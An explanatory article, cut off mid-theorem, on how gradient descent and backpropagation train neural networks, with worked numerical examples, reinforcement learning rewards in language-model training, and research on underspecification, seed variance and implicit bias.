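# How gradient descent shapes modern AI systems, and the limits it puts on what engineers can control

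## What does gradient descent do to a neural network?

Gradient descent is a procedure for making a quantity small by repeatedly adjusting the numbers it depends on. At each step, it works out whether slightly increasing each number would raise or lower the quantity, then moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers it. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested the method in 1847. Almost every current AI system, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, gets its behaviour from a version of gradient descent that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers at once.

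The engineers who build a neural network decide how its numbers combine, which examples it trains on and what counts as a mistake. They do not choose the final values of those numbers, which determine how the network behaves. How well people can predict, correct and direct that behavior is a practical problem for engineers and one of the central disputes in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The mechanics of gradient descent are simple enough to work through on paper.

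### A function with adjustable numbers

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. It receives an image as the brightness of its pixels and a text as a list of numbers standing for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds up the products, adds one more number, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. The multipliers and the added numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer.

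A person can set parameters by hand. In the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) builds a unit that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by 1, sums the results, adds −1.5, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Hanada can state the purpose of each of these numbers.

Hanada also trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The network has 3,210 parameters. It takes in 784 pixel values, passes them through two layers of four units each, and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. After training, it correctly classifies more than 80% of all the images, but under 60% of the 5s. Nobody chose the parameter values or decided that the network should do worse on 5s. By comparison, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, has 2.8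 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026).

### One step, worked by hand

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing. A common choice is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the network's output and the right answer.

The smallest possible model has one parameter, w, and computes y = wx. Suppose the data consist of one point: for the input x = 2 the right output is 6. A person sees at once that w should be 3. Gradient descent starts from an arbitrary value, say w = 1. The model then outputs 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes. For the squared error (wx − y)² calculus gives 2(wx − y)x, which here is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising w would lower the loss. The update rule is

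new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that the engineer sets. With a learning rate of 0.1, w becomes 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6, and the loss drops to 0.64. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Step | w | Output for x = 2 | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |
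| 3 | 2.984 | 5.968 | 0.001 | −0.128 |

Each step closes four fifths of the remaining distance to 3, so w approaches 3 but never reaches it. Whether w converges depends on the learning rate. At 0.25, w jumps from 1 to 5 and back forever, and the loss stays at 16. Above 0.25, w moves farther from 3 with each step.

With many parameters, the gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and the update rule applies to all of them at once. Hanada's notes use some short algebra to show why this works whatever the network is for. If the step is small enough, the loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared slopes. That sum cannot be negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss unless every slope is already zero. This guarantee holds only near the current parameter values. As Hanada points out, the procedure finds a local minimum, a point lower than everything around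 it, and there may be a lower one elsewhere.

### How the gradient reaches every layer

In a network with many layers, a parameter in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation computes all the slopes efficiently by starting at the output and working backwards one layer at a time, reusing at each layer what it computed for the layer after it.

Consider a network with two layers of one parameter each. The first layer computes h = ux and the second computes y = vh, with u = 0.5 and v = 2. For the same data point as before, h is 1 and the output is 2, again 4 too low. The backward pass calculates how the loss changes with each parameter, starting from the output, where the slope of the loss is 2 × (−4) = −8. Since the output is v times h, the slope for v is −8 × h = −8, and the slope for h is −8 × v = −16. Since h is u times x, the slope for u is −16 ×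 x = −16 × 2 = −32.

A learning rate of 0.03 moves u to 1.46 and v to 2.24. Changing u alone would have brought the output to 5.84, which is almost right. Changing both brings it to 6.54, which is too high, though the loss still falls from 16 to about 0.29. The output overshoots because each slope measures the effect of changing one parameter while all the others stay fixed. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general trait of gradient descent, which estimates the effect of each parameter independently and so tends to go too far and then correct itself.

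Backpropagation computes the gradient by multiplying together roughly one factor per layer. If each factor is about one half, the gradient after twenty layers is under a millionth of what it was, and the early layers hardly change during training. In one remedy that Hanada describes, each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so part of the gradient passes back undiminished. Engineers therefore choose some features of a network to keep the gradient usable, whatever the task.

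In practice, engineers modify the basic rule, and the version they use is called the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, so each step takes far less computation. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, has long been the standard for language models, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's weights as a single matrix and evens out the averaged gradient so that the update is about equally strong in every direction, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) explains. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites earlier work in which Muon matched AdamW with about half the computation.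 Pascanu and colleagues argue that the choice of optimizer also affects which solution training reaches.

Under all of these rules, a step uses the same inputs: the current parameters, a batch of examples, the loss and the slopes. The inputs don't include a reason why a weight should be larger, a plan for later steps or a description of the mechanism that the engineers would like to see. In the one-parameter model, the rule increases w because doing so lowers the loss, without ever representing the fact that 6 is three times 2.

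*Why does gradient descent matter?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, describes a trained network as "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer" through trial and error. "Trial and error" slightly undersells the method, because gradient descent computes a direction of improvement for every parameter instead of making random changes and keeping the good ones. This is why it works at all with trillions of parameters. The description is accurate, however, in that the direction concerns only the score.

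### What gets scored in a language model

A modern language model is trained in several stages. The update rule stays much the same throughout, but the data and the loss change, so the parameters move towards different values.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model reads a text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. The loss is the negative of this sum. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, that position adds 1.39 to the loss; at 0.5 it would add 0.69. Because the loss depends only on these probabilities, predicting a false statement in a training text lowers it just as well as predicting a true one.

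*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents this stage in unusual detail. The largest of its six models has about 375 billion parameters and was trained for 450,000 steps. Each step used about 34 million tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens. A "mid-training" stage followed, using the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were selected more carefully.

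A pretrained model can continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on demonstrations, such as a request paired with a good reply. The loss is still lower when the model assigns higher probability to the right tokens, but it now counts only the tokens of the reply. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as bringing out and formatting abilities that the model already has, more than adding new ones. Because the loss measures resemblance to the demonstrations, a reply that is better than the demonstration but worded differently has a higher loss.

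In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and a reward rates them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check where an answer is verifiable, as in mathematics or programming. Increasingly, another model does the rating. In *K2-Horizon*'s training on factual questions, a correct answer to an answerable question earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an admission of not knowing 0.25. For questions the model ought to decline, the admission earned 1 and any attempt at an answer earned 0. The engineers wanted a model that could recognize the limits of its knowledge, but they specified only these rewards, under which a guess at an answerable question earns more reward on average than an admission whenever its chance of being right exceeds one in four.

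*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, goes further by using the model in training as its own judge on tasks that are hard to check. The model judges against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek trains separate specialists this way for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trains one final model to match more than ten of them, where the score is the mismatch between its token probabilities and theirs. The order of stages also varies. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, alternates fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, using the best outputs of one round as demonstrations for the next.

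### How a reward changes the weights

Reinforcement learning raises a technical difficulty. Backpropagation needs a loss that varies smoothly with the parameters, and a test suite that passes or fails does not offer one. Nor does a human rater. The usual way round this is the policy gradient, which goes back to an algorithm named REINFORCE that Ronald Williams published in 1992. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes it out for language models. Leaving aside a division by the length of the output, it is

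∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an output the model produced, r is its reward, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that output. J is the expected reward, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and E is an average over prompts and sampled outputs. To raise the average reward, the training algorithm samples outputs from the model, computes which change to the parameters would make each one more probable, and makes that change in proportion to the reward.

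The derivation takes two lines. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible outputs, of probability times reward. The reward for a given output does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities need to be differentiated, and the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π turns the result back into an average over outputs the model produces. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends this to a model that acts in an environment over many steps. The environment's probabilities do not depend on the parameters either, so they drop out, leaving a sum of slopes for the tokens the model wrote. The update can therefore be computed without knowing how the environment works or why it gave a particular reward.

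The rule reinforces whatever came before a high reward. After one sampled output y, the parameters move by learning rate × r × ∇ log π(y). For a small step, the logarithm of y's probability then changes by learning rate × r × the squared length of that gradient. The squared length is never negative, so the change has the same sign as the reward. For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B, and a single parameter s sets the probability of A as 1/(1 + e^−s). At s = 0, each answer has probability 0.5. If the model produces A and receives a reward of 1, a learning rate of 1 raises s to 0.5 and the probability of A to 0.62. A second rewarded A raises the probability to 0.71. For the same reward, the updates would be identical whether A came from a sound derivation or a lucky guess.

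Current systems usually compare several attempts at the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both *K2-Horizon* and *DeepSeek-V4* use, gives each attempt a multiplier by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the success gets a multiplier of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In *K2-Horizon*'s version, the multiplier applies to every token the model wrote in that attempt, so a pointless detour on the way to a correct answer becomes more probable along with the useful steps. Over thousands of attempts this effect partly cancels out, because detours also appear in failures, but habits that correlate with reward are still reinforced, whether or not they cause it.

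The training records in *K2-Horizon* illustrate the rule. One copy of the flagship model was trained on office tasks, with reward deducted for invalid tool calls (requests to run a program or open a file). The share of attempts with an invalid call fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, with nearly all of the drop in the first 30 steps. The average reward after deductions, which is the quantity being optimized, rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but the score for the tasks alone rose only from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the improvement in reward therefore came from avoiding deductions.

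Because the policy gradient works on outputs that the model already produces, one would also expect much of the gain to come from making existing successes more frequent. The results are consistent with this. The chance that a single attempt solved a task rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, while the share of tasks solved by at least one of 32 attempts rose less, from 90.7% to 98.1%. The second increase means that training also enabled the model to solve some tasks that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts.

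### What engineers write and what training fills in

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four explicit components that define a deep learning system. The pretraining of *K2-Horizon*'s flagship model provides an example of each.

| Component | What the engineers wrote down for the flagship |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 61 layers; most contain 192 specialised sub-networks, of which 8 act on any one token |
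| Data | 15.1 trillion tokens in a chosen mixture |
| Objective | The probability of the actual next token |
| Learning rule | AdamW, with a peak learning rate of 0.00014 and 450,000 steps |

The learning rule includes the method for setting the starting weights, which are typically drawn at random from a bell curve whose width the engineers set. Everything else comes from training, which sets the values of 379 billion parameters that together fill 758 gigabytes.

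Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", and they expect a predictive theory of that process to emerge. Researchers can record every weight and every gradient at every step. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because the components interact nonlinearly and involve enormous numbers of variables. *K2-Horizon* is a good test of the claim because its developers published the data, the code, the logs and 380 intermediate checkpoints from the six models. Anyone can trace the arithmetic that produced a given weight's value, but this does not show what the weight is for.

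Even the explicit components depend a good deal on experiment. The *K2-Horizon* team chose its learning rates by trying many values on small models and extrapolating. While training *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss and found two modifications that prevented them, one of which caps certain values inside the network. They report that there is still no full theoretical explanation of why these modifications work.

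In ordinary software, by contrast, each line goes back to somebody's decision. A programmer who wants a function that triples its input writes "multiply by 3". Large programs still behave in ways that nobody foresaw, and no single person may understand all of one, but a fault usually leads to particular lines that someone can read and rewrite. AI developers also write code of this kind, which adjusts the numbers in the network. *If Anyone Builds It* identifies this as a source of confusion in public debate. An expert can truthfully claim to know that code thoroughly while knowing little about how the finished network arrives at an answer.

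When Hanada's digit network misreads too many fives, there is no line of code about fives to correct. Its author could add more fives to the data, weight errors on fives more heavily in the loss, or widen the layers from four units to forty. Each of these changes the setup for gradient descent, and the network then has to be trained again.

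## Why does the objective not settle which network results?

Suppose someone trains Hanada's digit network a second time, with the same images, loss and learning rate but a different random seed. The seed is the number that determines the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The 3,210 weights will come out different. Often this makes no practical difference, but sometimes two networks that did equally well on every test behave differently on a new kind of input.

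### When the choice between solutions matters

The earlier two-layer model computes y = vux, and its one data point has a target output of 6 when x = 2. The loss is zero for any u and v whose product is 3, such as 1 and 3, or 0.5 and 6. Every such pair computes y = 3x, so it does not matter which one training reaches. In larger networks, too, different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged, so Hanada's two layers of four units can compute the same function in 24 × 24 = 576 arrangements.

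Suppose a model computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, in which both inputs are 1 and the right output is 3. The loss is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 3. Because the inputs are equal, the slopes for the two weights are equal, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. Weights that start at 1 and 0 end at 2 and 1, while weights that start at 0 and 1 end at 1 and 2. (Starting both at zero gives 1.5 and 1.5, the smallest weights that fit.) These models give the same output whenever the two inputs are equal. But if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, and the training data doesn't show which is right.

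D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a general definition. Let R(f) be the average loss of a function f on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. With ε as a small tolerance, the near-optimal functions that a network can represent form the set

F* = { f : R(f) ≤ lowest attainable R + ε }

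Training is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. This causes trouble when those members disagree on inputs from some other source. The definition counts functions rather than parameter settings, so it excludes harmless cases such as the pairs with uv = 3, which all give the same function. Because R covers fresh examples, underspecification differs from overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. Testing on held-out data can detect overfitting, but it cannot distinguish between members of F*.

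D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong solution fits the data best. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks did predict the diagnosis, so the solution with the lowest loss had to use them, and identically trained copies would probably share the defect. When training is underspecified, a sound solution has as low a loss as a faulty one, and different runs can have different faults.

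D'Amour and colleagues' simplest demonstration is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 1.2 and D = 1 both grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. But the peak depends on the product βD, and the usual formula gives a peak of 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When they fitted the two parameters by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

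Whether two solutions are equivalent also depends on the inputs considered. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from one trained network and shifted its weights in directions that barely affected its outputs, correcting any drift after each step. From small networks that hold three bits in memory, they found others that still scored above 99.9% on the task. One of these lost the stored bits when the pause between inputs was unusually long, and another was less robust to disturbances. Huang and colleagues were looking for unusual networks, which ordinary training may never reach.

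### Identical training, different behaviour

Much of the early evidence from real systems concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run began from the same pretrained weights, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind as the training examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

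The researchers then tried sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts. For example, "the nurse called the pilot" does not imply "the pilot called the nurse." On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that assumes a sentence implies anything made up of its own words gets all of these pairs wrong, though that assumption works well enough on the training data. Even the best model was only modestly above chance, so the runs differed more in how badly they failed than in whether they had mastered the grammar. McCoy and colleagues tested six broad categories, and the models were fairly consistent in five of them.

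*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 models. Those that used sentence structure and those that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for the effect in a wider range of systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on about 300 million images. They tested both models on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on versions with heavy artificial corruption. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

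| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

Accuracy on ordinary images was at best weakly related to accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have found the networks that did best on corrupted images by choosing those that did best on ordinary ones.

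The medical results are less clear-cut. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy on different skin types, but chance could plausibly explain the variation for all but one of the four types examined.

The team pretrained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a task that involves working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The models' tendency to link professions with a gender varied much more. Its correlation with the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a second task.

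Some of the variation between seeds arises only because test sets are small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar test examples. Most of the apparent difference between seeds therefore came from which examples were in the test set. For the larger BERT the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between the trained networks. The choice of test examples also cannot explain the spread in accuracy on pixelated images. Independent random errors on ImageNet's 50,000 test images would produce a spread of about 0.2 points, but the ResNet-50 copies had a spread of 2.4.

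Later work found larger differences between networks in robustness to small input changes, which matters for safety-critical uses. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For each network, Le and Cao ran a program that tries to prove that no tiny change to an image can alter the network's answer. The program succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. They limited the program to five minutes per image, so some of this variation may reflect how easy a network is to analyse rather than how robust it is.

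### Two rules that agree on every training document

In most of these experiments nobody knows exactly which solutions were available, but in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) built a case where two are known in advance. They trained 26-million-parameter models on documents in an artificial language. Translated into English, a document might state three times that Ana's city is Oslo, then once that it is Lima, with statements about other people in between, and finally ask for Ana's city. The right answer is the value stated last. But in every document the old value appears several times and the new one only once, so "take the latest value" and "take the rarest value" always give the same answer. The two rules therefore have exactly the same loss.

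Liao and Liang varied how often the old value appeared and how far the update was from the question, which gave 25 configurations. They trained three models on each configuration, using different seeds, and all 75 models answered at least 99.9% of questions correctly.

To tell the rules apart, they edited new documents. In the example, the edit changes the second and third mentions of Oslo to Lima. Lima is still the latest value and the right answer, but Oslo is now the rarest. If a model relies on rarity, the edit should raise the odds it gives to Oslo relative to Lima. If it relies only on recency, the odds should not change, and if repetition strengthens a value, they should fall. The table shows the share of edited documents in which the odds moved towards the rarer value.

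| Copies of old value | Typical distance from update to question | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 statements | 10% | 48% | 98% |
| 3 | 5 statements | 13% | 97% | 27% |
| 5 | 2 statements | 78% | 18% | 97% |
| 12 | 5 statements | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In 13 of the 25 configurations, the results from the three seeds spanned more than 30 percentage points. Sampling error for a single figure is about 2.5 points, and repeating a run with the same seed reproduced its training losses exactly.

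These percentages show the direction of a shift but not its size, so they make the seeds look more opposed than they were. In the first row, the first seed's odds typically moved by only about 2%, close to what a pure recency rule would give. The third seed's odds typically rose by a factor of two to four. Liao and Liang do not assign either named rule to a particular model, since other mechanisms could produce the same shifts.

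Other results did repeat across seeds. Before the models learned to look up the right entry, many relied on copying the value at a fixed distance from the end, which gives the right answer at most a third of the time. They stopped using this shortcut sooner when the old value appeared more often, after roughly 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average with three copies and about 400 with sixteen. Dropping the shortcut lowers the loss, whereas switching between recency and rarity does not change it. Liao and Liang conclude that the data determined when a mechanism appeared but not which one.

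Unfinished training may explain some of the differences between seeds. In one run the share rose from 36% to 86% between steps 8,000 and 12,000 while accuracy stayed at 100%, and retraining on a schedule twice as long changed some results by up to 55 points. But in the configuration with the widest gap, the seeds stayed about 88 points apart throughout the second half of training.

### Which part of the randomness matters

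A seed affects several things at once, and Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) ruled out some of them in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a speech transcription model, six times on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, with a different seed each time. On other audiobook recordings, the six models' word error rates, roughly the share of words a model gets wrong, differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The model with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

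Harder recordings account for part of the difference. The spread between seeds, relative to the average error rate, was 1.1% on easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.

The starting weights cannot explain the spread, because all six runs began from identical copies of the released model. That leaves the order of the examples and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Ginjala and colleagues retrained four of the seeds without dropout. 78% of the spread remained on their main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, and 92% to 96% remained on three other measures. The order of the examples is therefore the leading candidate. It can matter because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier batches produced, so reordering the same batches changes the path of training. The researchers do not call it the only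 cause, because they did not control the processes that loaded the data or the order in which the graphics processors added up numbers, which affects rounding.

For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six models differed by 4.68 points. The usual margin of error, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A developer who trained only one model would see this margin but not the difference between models.

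### Do more data and larger models remove the freedom?

The best evidence that seeds matter less in larger models comes from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They used models from *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of language models in five sizes with ten seeds each, and compared five of the seeds at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each of 4,662 positions in ordinary text, they measured how far apart two models' predictions were by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

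KL(p, q) = Σ p(word) · log [ p(word) / q(word) ]

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word (strictly, token). The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, with the rest going to a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.37.

The models went through four phases. For the first 16 steps they all gave nearly equal probabilities to every word. Up to about step 256 they became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Then, as they started to use context, they moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, even though their losses kept falling. After that they slowly became more alike again. The larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare words, the models finished further apart than they had started.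 They also agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of".

Some of this convergence follows from the objective. The average loss on next-word prediction has a minimum, which a model reaches only if its probabilities match those of the source that produced the text. Two models close to that minimum must therefore make similar predictions on typical text. They can still differ on rare words, which come up in so few positions that the differences add little to the average loss.

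Fehlauer and colleagues took their test text from the same collection as the training text. Their result is therefore compatible with the speech experiment, in which the models also agreed closely on familiar material. It leaves open how closely larger models would agree on unfamiliar inputs.

There is less evidence from larger language models because training many copies is expensive. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with eight seeds and found that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed, while a measure based on the loss was fairly stable. At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that three seeds differed by 0.5 points in average benchmark score but by 1.6 points on a grammar test. The 8-billion-parameter version of the speech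 model still had a spread of 2.66 points on Common Voice, compared with 0.06 on audiobooks.

Larger models can be more likely to reach a particular good outcome. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share in the successful group rose gradually with model size until it included most of the models. The results for the image classifiers were more mixed. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images. Its copies differed less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but more than twice as much when the contrast changed.

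More data helps only if the new examples distinguish between the solutions. Liao and Liang's models each saw about four million documents, none of them repeated, and another four million of the same kind would have left recency and rarity exactly tied. Counts from later in an epidemic, when the curve starts to bend, would separate β from D, but more counts from the first days would not. In the speech study, going from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings increased the spread between seeds by about a third. Going to 960 hours, with harder recordings included, reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

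Training data for one task can also affect which rule a network learns for another. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can't swim can run" should become "Can the dog that can't swim run?", which requires finding the main verb. The training questions included only cases where a cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, gives the same result. Most of the models also practised copying sentences unchanged. When the copied sentences had clauses in the middle, like the one about the dog, most of the 50 runs with different random seeds learned the proper rule for questions. When a tenth of the copied sentences had their clauses at the end instead, some of the runs that settled on a rule learned the proper one and others learned the cruder one.

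When the training questions had no clauses in the middle, none of the 50 models, each trained from a different seed, learned the proper rule, although both rules fitted every training question equally well. Retraining with new seeds would not have revealed that the objective left this choice open, because all 50 models failed on the same sentences. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat variation between seeds as a conservative test. Variation can show that the objective leaves a choice open, but agreement may only mean that training consistently favours one option.

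## Which solutions does gradient descent favour?

The shared failure of Qin and colleagues' 50 models is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) traces this tendency to the training algorithm, the starting weights, the path training takes and how the parameters enter the function. In very small models, researchers can calculate the effect of each exactly.

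### Three perfect fits to one equation

Take again the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, this time with a single training example whose input is (1, 2) and whose right output is 5. The loss is zero whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the solutions form a whole line. The squared error is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is

2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−10, −20). With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step leads to (0.5, 1) and the second to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2).

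If the weights start at (3, 0) instead, the gradient still points along (1, 2), so w₂ rises twice as much as w₁ and training ends at (3.4, 0.8).

A third run starts near zero but writes each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient descent adjusts u₁ and u₂. The slope for each u contains that u as a factor, so a weight near zero moves very slowly. If the steps are small, each weight grows in proportion to its current size, and w₂'s percentage growth rate is twice w₁'s. If both weights start at 0.0001, then by the time w₁ has grown about 158-fold, w₂ has grown about 158², or 25,000-fold, and the loss is zero. The weights end near (0.016, 2.49), and smaller starting values bring them closer to (0, 2.5).

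| Training run | Final weights | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| From (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| From (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Weights as squares, from near zero | about (0, 2.5) | about 0 |

All three models fit the training example perfectly, and they disagree about an input that the example says nothing about.

### Why the run from zero ends at (1, 2)

With any number of training examples, the gradient of the squared error is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the error for that example. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the span of the training inputs, meaning that they are always a sum of multiples of those inputs.

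Call the final weights w\* and suppose that they fit perfectly. Any other perfect fit can be written as w\* + z, where z gives an output of zero for every training input. This means that z is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and so also to w\*. By Pythagoras' theorem,

|w\* + z|² = |w\*|² + |z|²

Every other perfect fit is therefore longer than w\*, which is why w\* is called the "minimum-norm solution". In the example, z must be a multiple of (2, −1). The run from (3, 0) ended at (1, 2) plus 1.2 × (2, −1), whose squared length is 5 + 7.2 = 12.2. The extra piece was present in the starting point, and no gradient could remove it. The same argument applies to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), since the gradient of a batch is also a sum of multiples of training inputs.

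An engineer could reach (1, 2) by adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights to the loss, then shrinking the penalty towards zero. Gradient descent from zero gives the same result without the penalty. Zhao shows that when each weight is the square of a trained parameter and starts near zero, training instead approaches the non-negative solution whose weights have the smallest sum, which tends to set many weights to almost zero. Neither bias guarantees good predictions, because whether the right output for (1, 0) is 1, 3.4 or 0 depends on where the data came from.

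### The maximum-margin theorem

Classifiers need a different analysis, because the usual classification losses approach zero only as the weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier, which computes w · x and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. It requires that

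- some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly;
- the loss is smooth and always decreasing, with a tail that shrinks exponentially, as the standard logistic loss does;
- the learning rate is fixed and small enough.

From any starting point, the direction of the weights then converges to that of

ŵ = the shortest w for which yₙ(w · xₙ) ≥ 1 for every example n

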